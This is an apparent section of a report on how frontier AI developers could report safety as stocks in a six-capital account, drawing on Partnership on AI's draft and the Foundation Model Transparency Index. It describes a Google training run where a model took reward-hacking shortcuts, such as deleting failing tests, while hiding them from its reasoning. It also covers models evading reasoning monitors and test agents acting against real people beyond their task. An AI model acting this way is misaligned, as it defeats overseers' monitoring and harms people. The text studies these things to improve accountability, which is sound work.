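These reports would cover only the company's impacts, not risks to the company, according to Deloitte's *EFRAG Launches Public Consultation on Exposure Draft for ESRS-40a* (2026). That is close to what Flower wanted from integrated reporting. However, EY's *EFRAG consults on sustainability reporting standards for non-EU groups* notes that EFRAG may let companies limit some disclosures to impacts connected with the EU. A report might then omit a loss of control in a Californian test environment. EFRAG (2026) expects the first reports to cover 2028 and come out in 2029. Because the rules are based on the ESRS, a developer would still have to devise its own disclosures on AI.

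### Impacts without stocks

Partnership on AI lists the integrated reporting framework among the sources of the ISSB's standards, but its own draft does not use the six capitals. The draft's questions cover impacts directly, including irreversible ones and ones that have not happened yet. To rank impacts, a company can consider how many people each would reach, how severe it would be, and whether the victims could be restored to their previous state. These questions suit a catastrophe much better than the capitals do. If thieves stole the weights of a dangerous model, a six-capital report might record a loss of intellectual capital. Answering the draft's questions would lead the developer to the bigger problem that it could never recover every copy.

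The draft also keeps both financial and impact materiality, and a company uses whichever definition its law or reporting standard provides. A developer that reports only to American investors could therefore follow the draft closely and still leave out a harm that had no effect on its finances.

The draft's main omission is any stock that a reader could see running down. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, and the ten most experienced leave. It replaces them with ten new graduates and spends the savings on software for the team. The developer could report the same staff and budget figures as the year before. Under the six capitals, it should recognise the lost experience as a fall in human capital.

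The draft comes closest to this idea in its questions about advantages in "brand, culture, trust, and talent" and how durable they are. But it treats them as advantages over competitors, so a developer could truthfully answer that its talent was still better than its rivals' in a year when every developer had lost good people. Under integrated reporting, the developer would at least be asked what had changed since last year, though the South African reports showed that this would not guarantee a better answer.

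### Metrics at an early stage

Partnership on AI says that metrics for AI's impacts, risks and opportunities are "in the early stages of development", and that many of them do not suit numerical measurement. It asks companies to judge which figures would help readers make decisions. Its suggestions include the safety of AI systems, incident reports and audit results, but it gives no units or definitions for them. American mines, by comparison, all report injuries in the same unit, per 200,000 hours worked.

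The admission is fair, and a premature metric could do harm. If every developer had to publish the percentage of dangerous requests its models refused, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to test with requests that were more obviously dangerous. But a company can report consistently without a perfect metric. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend that AI companies use the same methods and reporting boundaries from year to year. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. A developer could follow their advice now by publishing its definition of an incident and, whenever it changed the definition, giving that year's count under both the old and new definitions.

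### Who reads which report

The draft ends with a table that rates eight kinds of report for six groups of readers. "Primary" means that a group uses the report widely, "relevant" that it often does, and "limited" that some of its members may. These are the ratings for five of the reports and five of the groups:

| Report | Investors | Civil society and unions | Regulators | Insurers | Safety researchers |
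|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Limited |
| European sustainability statements | Primary | Primary | Primary | Relevant | Limited |
| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Limited | Relevant |
| System cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary |

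None of the eight kinds of report is a primary source for both investors and safety researchers. Safety researchers need to know how a particular model behaved in a given test, while investors mostly want to know about the company as a whole. A report with enough detail for researchers would overwhelm investors, and shortening it would leave researchers little they could check. Allison-Hope and Wallace also conclude that no single report will satisfy all of these needs.

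The ratings, though, are Partnership on AI's general judgement of how people use today's reports. Securities filings are of limited use to safety researchers partly because companies put so little about safety in them. Investors may likewise make little use of incident reports because nobody sends them any. That could change if incidents were disclosed in securities filings, since mutual funds paid more attention to mines' safety orders when the orders appeared there.

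A sensible arrangement would keep the separate reports but repeat a few important facts in all of them. If a developer lost control of a model six times in a year, the incident reports could describe each case, and the annual report could give the total and explain the board's response. Companies don't usually link their reports this way at present. Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell (2025), in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, reviewed more than 200 reports and policies from 50 companies for Partnership on AI. Some companies' formal reports mentioned system cards, but none included the cards' findings.

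Insurers are an exception to the divide because they use securities filings, system cards and incident reports as primary sources. An insurer must price both the harm a model could do and the company's ability to pay. But insurers have the least reason to keep asking questions about a catastrophe too large to insure, which Anthropic has warned its investors about.

### How much to leave to the company

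The best argument for using existing standards is that companies already have the staff and procedures to apply them. Partnership on AI cites a KPMG finding that 96% of the world's 250 largest companies report on their sustainability impacts. A developer could add AI to such a report next year without waiting for a new standard. Using existing standards would also avoid what happened to the IIRC, which built a separate framework and lost its independence 11 years after it was founded.

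Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues offer another argument for starting with materiality in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025). They would tie AI reporting to effects on a company's operations, customers or financial results, which courts and investors already understand, rather than to technical thresholds like the computing limit in California's SB 53. This would work well for harms that have already become expensive, but less well for near misses. Like the SEC's cybersecurity rule, it might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

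The argument against relying on materiality is that the company applies the test to itself. Partnership on AI tells companies to disregard any requirement in a standard if the resulting information would not be material, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. South Africa's 158-page reports show that this happens. But a company often benefits from leaving something out, and if its report doesn't mention losses of control, readers can't tell whether there were none or the company considered them immaterial. The draft sets no minimum disclosure, since it only lists points for the company to consider.

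The 2025 review suggests how companies use this freedom. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 84% of the 50 companies mentioned the risk of breaking laws on technology, and 80% mentioned cyberattacks, data loss or system failures. Only 32% mentioned AI's effects on workers, and 6% mentioned its effects on national or global security. Three of the 25 technology companies mentioned these effects on security. Disclosures on the same topic also varied widely between similar companies in the same industry.

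These figures overstate how much companies disclosed, because the researchers counted a topic as covered if a company mentioned it at all, and some of the text was boilerplate. Companies described effects on people and society almost entirely without numbers. The researchers conclude that companies need better guidance, which would help those that want to report on AI but don't know how. But a lack of guidance is probably not the only problem, because companies were most forthcoming about risks to themselves, where an omission could lead investors to sue.

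Partnership on AI was still inviting comments on the draft at the end of September, and no outside organisation seems to have published a detailed response. The change most worth asking for is a short list of facts that every frontier developer would report, whether or not it considered them material. Congress set a similar rule for mine owners, who must disclose every imminent danger order even if they consider it immaterial to investors.

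## A trial six-capital account for a frontier developer

A short list of facts that every frontier developer must report could start from the six capitals. For each capital, the list would need to name a stock that matters for safety, an indicator of whether it is growing or shrinking, and an outsider who could check the figure. Developers publish few of these figures now, which would make the list harder to introduce.

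*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on how much developers disclose. This latest edition scored 13 companies on 100 items about their main foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. A company earned a point for each item it disclosed adequately. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall probably comes from stricter marking, since 55 of the items were new and only nine were unchanged. But companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

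Thirty-four of the items cover the resources that go into building a model, such as data, labour, chips, energy and money. These are close to what integrated reporting calls inputs. Companies disclosed them least, earning an average of 27% of the points, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its distribution and use. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points, while IBM earned all of them. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose this much, but IBM builds much smaller models than the frontier developers. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

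The account below is an illustration created for this reference and is not part of any standard. The counts out of 13 come from Wan and colleagues and describe 2025.

| Capital | Stock | What raises or lowers it | Possible indicator | What developers publish | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Money for safety work | Fundraising and revenue raise it; budget cuts lower it | Safety spending as a share of research spending | IBM and Writer give the cost of a model, with no separate figure for safety | Financial auditors |
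| Manufactured | Computing capacity for safety work | New chips raise it; training runs and products compete for it | Safety teams' share of computing capacity | DeepSeek, IBM and Writer disclose how they divide capacity among teams | Cloud providers, from usage records |
| Intellectual | Security of model weights; reliability of safety tests | Better defences and new tests raise it; thefts, and models that recognise tests, lower it | Results of staged break-ins; share of planted faults that tests detect | 8 of 13 describe how they protect weights; 4 of 13 published risk tests at release | Security firms, METR, government testers |
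| Human | Experience of safety staff; working conditions of contract data workers | Hiring, training and fair pay raise it; departures and exhaustion lower it | Departures by length of service; contractors' pay, location and protections | 3 of 13 disclose how they organise staff; IBM met the index's standard on data workers | Survey firms, labour inspectors, unions |
| Social and relationship | Users' safety; public trust | Safeguards and honesty raise it; injuries, fraud and concealment lower it | Serious harms per million users; repeated surveys | No company gives detailed figures on use, so outsiders can't calculate rates | Health authorities, police, polling firms |
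| Natural | Clean air, water and minerals | Efficiency and clean power protect it; more computing depletes it | Yearly energy, water and emissions for each model | Some company totals and per-prompt estimates | Auditors, utilities |

### Safety staff and contract workers

An account of a stock has an opening balance, additions, losses and a closing balance. Suppose a developer starts the year with 40 safety researchers with 200 years of relevant experience between them. Five leave, taking 50 years of experience with them. The 35 who stay gain a year each, and ten recruits bring one year each. The developer ends the year with 45 researchers and 195 years of experience. Its stock of experience has shrunk by 2.5% even though its headcount has grown by 12.5%, and a reader would want to know why five senior people left.

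Years of experience are a crude measure of skill, and they don't show whether staff still trust the release process. An outside firm could survey staff anonymously about this. At present, outsiders usually can't do even the simple calculation, because most developers don't disclose who works on what. AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer were the only companies in the index that adequately described how they organised the staff behind their main model.

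Contract data workers write example answers and rate model outputs, and developers can use this work to teach a model which requests to refuse. A rater who has to judge hundreds of violent conversations a day will probably make more mistakes, so bad working conditions can make the model less safe as well as harming the worker. The index awards a point for disclosing how a developer's main sources of human-made data pay their workers, where the workers are, and what protections they have. IBM earned this point. Mistral and xAI earned none of the 12 points for disclosing data acquisition, including this one. These disclosures would be difficult to check because the workers may be in several countries and work for a subcontractor, so the developer would need a right of inspection in its contracts with vendors.

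### Model weights, safety tests and computing capacity

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent theft. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about keeping them by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make new disclosures.

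A developer might object that describing its defences would help attackers, but Wan and colleagues think the detail they ask for would reduce security little, if at all. They point out that Anthropic and Google both provided it, though both companies cite security as a reason for withholding other information. However, a description of defences does not show whether they work. The results of a simulated attack by an outside firm would be a better indicator, including how far the attackers got and how long the developer took to notice.

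The reliability of a safety test is the chance that it detects a hazard when one is present. A developer could measure this by planting faults. If it trained 50 small models to misbehave in known ways and its testers caught 35 of them, the detection rate would be 70%. Repeating this every year with new faults would show whether the tests remained as reliable.

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how dangerous they are. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

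A developer that reports a lot of safety work may still leave out what that work achieved. Google (2025) listed more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety under the heading "responsible AI outcomes". In integrated reporting, these papers are outputs, and the outcome would be whatever Google can now detect or prevent because of them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute could check some of these claims. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it depends on developers for access.

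Safety researchers also need chips and compete for them with the teams that train and sell models, so the useful figure is their share of the total chips. IBM disclosed more than most developers by breaking down the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, about $10 million, but the breakdown doesn't show how much it spent on safety. IBM spent $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on finding good training settings, the final training run, and later training and experiments.

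### Users and public trust

Harm to users fits badly into the six capitals. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a vital medicine and they die, the developer would record the death under the nearest heading, social and relationship capital, as damage to its relationship with the public. A developer should report the number of people seriously harmed, whatever heading it uses.

Outsiders would also need to know how many people use the model, and for what. Wan and colleagues found that companies earned, on average, only a quarter of the available points for usage data. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a later review of 13 developers, describes uneven progress and warns that developers increasingly share information privately. Its researchers examined more than 150 documents for four practices, including the reporting of incidents and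 policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

Public trust is easier to measure but can be a misleading guide to safety. When Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its feedback platforms, the public did not know, so trust could not fall until Anthropic disclosed the lapse, after the filters were back on. A developer that cared only about its score in trust surveys would not have disclosed it. Because these surveys measure what people believe about a developer's safety, they are useful mainly alongside evidence of its actual safety.

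### One entry in full: Google's training run

Google has published enough about one training run to fill in a single entry properly. That entry records a stock of intellectual capital, the developer's ability to check on a model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic put the same ability at risk when it exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to look for reward hacking, in which the model earns a good grade in training by taking a shortcut. For example, a model asked to repair a program might delete the test that the program fails. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning while still taking it.

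*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google gave the first two results as percentage changes, so the table sets the starting level at 100. The last row follows from the one above it.

| Measure | Start of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the written reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
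| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning revealed | 88.8% | 63.6% |

There were more signs of shortcuts, and the model's reasoning revealed a smaller share of them. If Google had published only the first row, the model would have seemed to be improving, because it discussed shortcuts 61% less.

The two changes compound each other. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose in line with the signs of them, to 126, unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. Most of the 61% fall in terminology must then have some other explanation, such as the model mentioning a shortcut once where it used to discuss it at length. Word counts were a poor measure of the number of shortcuts even before the model had a reason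 to avoid the words.

In a comparable run after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

The entry would therefore have an opening balance of 88.8%, a loss of 25.2 percentage points from the penalty, and a closing balance of 63.6%. It would also record a gain, because Google learned how much damage this mistake can do. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not measure a loss in the Gemini models that people use. An outside checker would need both the reasoning and the solutions, and would need to ask how Google identified shortcuts that the model did not mention. If some of those shortcuts left no obvious sign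 in the solution either, 36.4% is an underestimate.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that newer models are harder to monitor, so the loss of this stock is not confined to one mistake at Google.

The opening balance may also be wrong. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not exist yet. An account from that time would have overstated how far people could rely on the model's reasoning. Companies restate old financial accounts when they find an error, and a developer could restate its six-capital account in the same way.

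### Losses that have not happened yet

A stock account records past losses, but catastrophic risk is a chance of future loss. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The developer then has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one, and still a 90% chance if the annual risk is ten times as high. In both cases its record of harm would probably be clean, as the record of Vale's dam was until it collapsed.

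The best reply is that most of the stocks in the account are safeguards, and losing one makes a later catastrophe more likely. A developer that loses its best testers has already suffered a loss, which it can report before any accident they might have prevented.

Bank accounting offers some support for this reply, because banks' accounts can include losses that may never happen. Under the old international rules, a bank generally recorded a loss on a loan only once there was evidence that the borrower was in trouble. Critics blamed this for delaying the recognition of losses in the 2008 financial crisis. A newer standard, IFRS 9, requires banks to record expected losses in advance. In a simple version, the bank multiplies the amount of the loan by the chance of default and the share it would lose. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss on default would have an expected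 loss of $8,000.

But banks can estimate those percentages from many thousands of earlier defaults, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The 25-point loss in Google's training run shows that one check on the model became less reliable, but not how much more likely a catastrophe would be if the same thing happened to a frontier model. An account of capitals can therefore show whether a risk has risen or fallen, but rarely by how much.

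The account can even be wrong about whether risk has risen or fallen, because risk also depends on what the models can do. METR thought Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and that is not a stock in any of the six capitals. If a developer kept the same staff, tests and security while its models became much more capable, its account would show no losses even though the danger had increased. The developer would still need a risk report to explain whether its safeguards were adequate for its latest model. The account could improve that report by listing the safeguards that had weakened, so that readers could check whether the developer had dealt with each one.

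### Setting gains against losses

Suppose a developer releases a model two months early and earns an extra $500 million. It cuts testing short to do so and loses several experienced testers, and its board values these losses at $100 million. If the board adds up the capitals, it will conclude that the developer created $400 million of value. The integrated reporting framework does not require this calculation, but it does not rule out the reasoning.

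Economists have argued about a similar problem in the use of natural resources. Under weak sustainability, a view associated with Robert Solow, one kind of capital can make up for another. A country that uses up its oil can leave the next generation just as well off by investing the proceeds in factories and schools. Under strong sustainability, which Herman Daly defended, some kinds of natural capital have no adequate substitute, since more fishing boats are of no use in a sea without fish. The two views lead to different tests:

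- **Weak sustainability:** the total value of all the capitals must not fall.
- **Strong sustainability:** each capital that has no adequate substitute must stay above its own minimum, whatever happens to the others.

Both apply to AI, but to different rows of the account. A developer that runs short of computing capacity can usually rent more, so money is a reasonable substitute. Money can also replace experienced testers, but this may take years, and the developer may release several models in the meantime. Money can't recover stolen weights or bring back someone who has died. The $400 million gain is therefore meaningful only if the developer can buy back what it lost before it needs it again.

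The best reply to the objection is therefore to set a fixed minimum for each of the most important stocks and report the stock's level next to it. If the minimum were 80% for the share of shortcuts that a model's reasoning reveals, the model in Google's run would have passed at the start and failed at the end, even if revenue had risen or the safety team had grown.

AISI has shown how a minimum can work in practice. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designed them. AISI could do less to check developers'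 models during the pause, which shows that keeping one safeguard above its minimum can temporarily weaken another.

Deciding where to set the minimum is much harder. Biologists can estimate how many fish must survive for a population to recover, though they sometimes get it wrong. Nobody has comparable evidence for the 80% in the example above, or for the number of experienced testers a developer needs. A suitable minimum for today's models may also be too low for next year's, so someone would have to review it before each major release and raise it as capability increases.

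A developer that sets its own minimum has a reason to set it low, and can lower it later, much as Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Minimums would be more reliable if a regulator set them and could delay a release that fell short. A published minimum would still be useful without a regulator, because readers could see when a developer missed it or changed it.

### When an indicator becomes a target

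Goodhart's law is usually summarised as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Google's training run is a clear example. The penalty led the model to mention shortcuts less, while the signs of shortcuts increased.

A company could respond to a published indicator in much the same way. If investors watched departures from the safety team, managers could transfer unhappy researchers to another team before they resigned. If newspapers ranked developers by days of testing, a developer could leave a finished model on a test server for a month with hardly anyone examining it. The number of reported harms would fall if the developer made its complaint form harder to find.

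The transparency index has faced a mild version of this problem. In earlier editions, companies could earn a point for stating that a language model was capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Such changes make the scores more meaningful but harder to compare from year to year.

The index includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a good one. However, making disclosure a target is less of a problem than targeting most other indicators, because disclosure is the purpose of the index. A company that describes its weight security to gain a point still tells readers something about that security.

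The best reply to the objection is to publish indicators in pairs, so that manipulating one shows up in the other. Readers could tell that the fall in shortcut terminology was misleading because Google also checked the solutions. A developer could publish days of testing alongside the share of planted faults its testers found, and staff departures alongside transfers out of the safety team. It could also compare its own count of harms to users with complaints to regulators, which it does not control.

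Paired figures will not stop a developer from manipulating both, so it also matters who produces them. An outside tester could choose the planted faults and keep them secret until the exercise was over. It could reuse some each year so that readers could follow a trend, and replace the rest so that the developer could not prepare for them all. Other researchers could not check a secret test, so publishing it after a delay is a reasonable compromise for faults that would not help anyone misuse a model.

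Developers may also avoid setting a target where they have no good measure. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of some of its highest-priority goals. Cheng points out that it has no goal for alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. A poor target for alignment could easily do harm, as the penalty in Google's run did. But Anthropic could still publish several measures of alignment without promising a particular score on any of them. Readers could then follow the trend, and its researchers would have less reason to train a model to do well on the measures.
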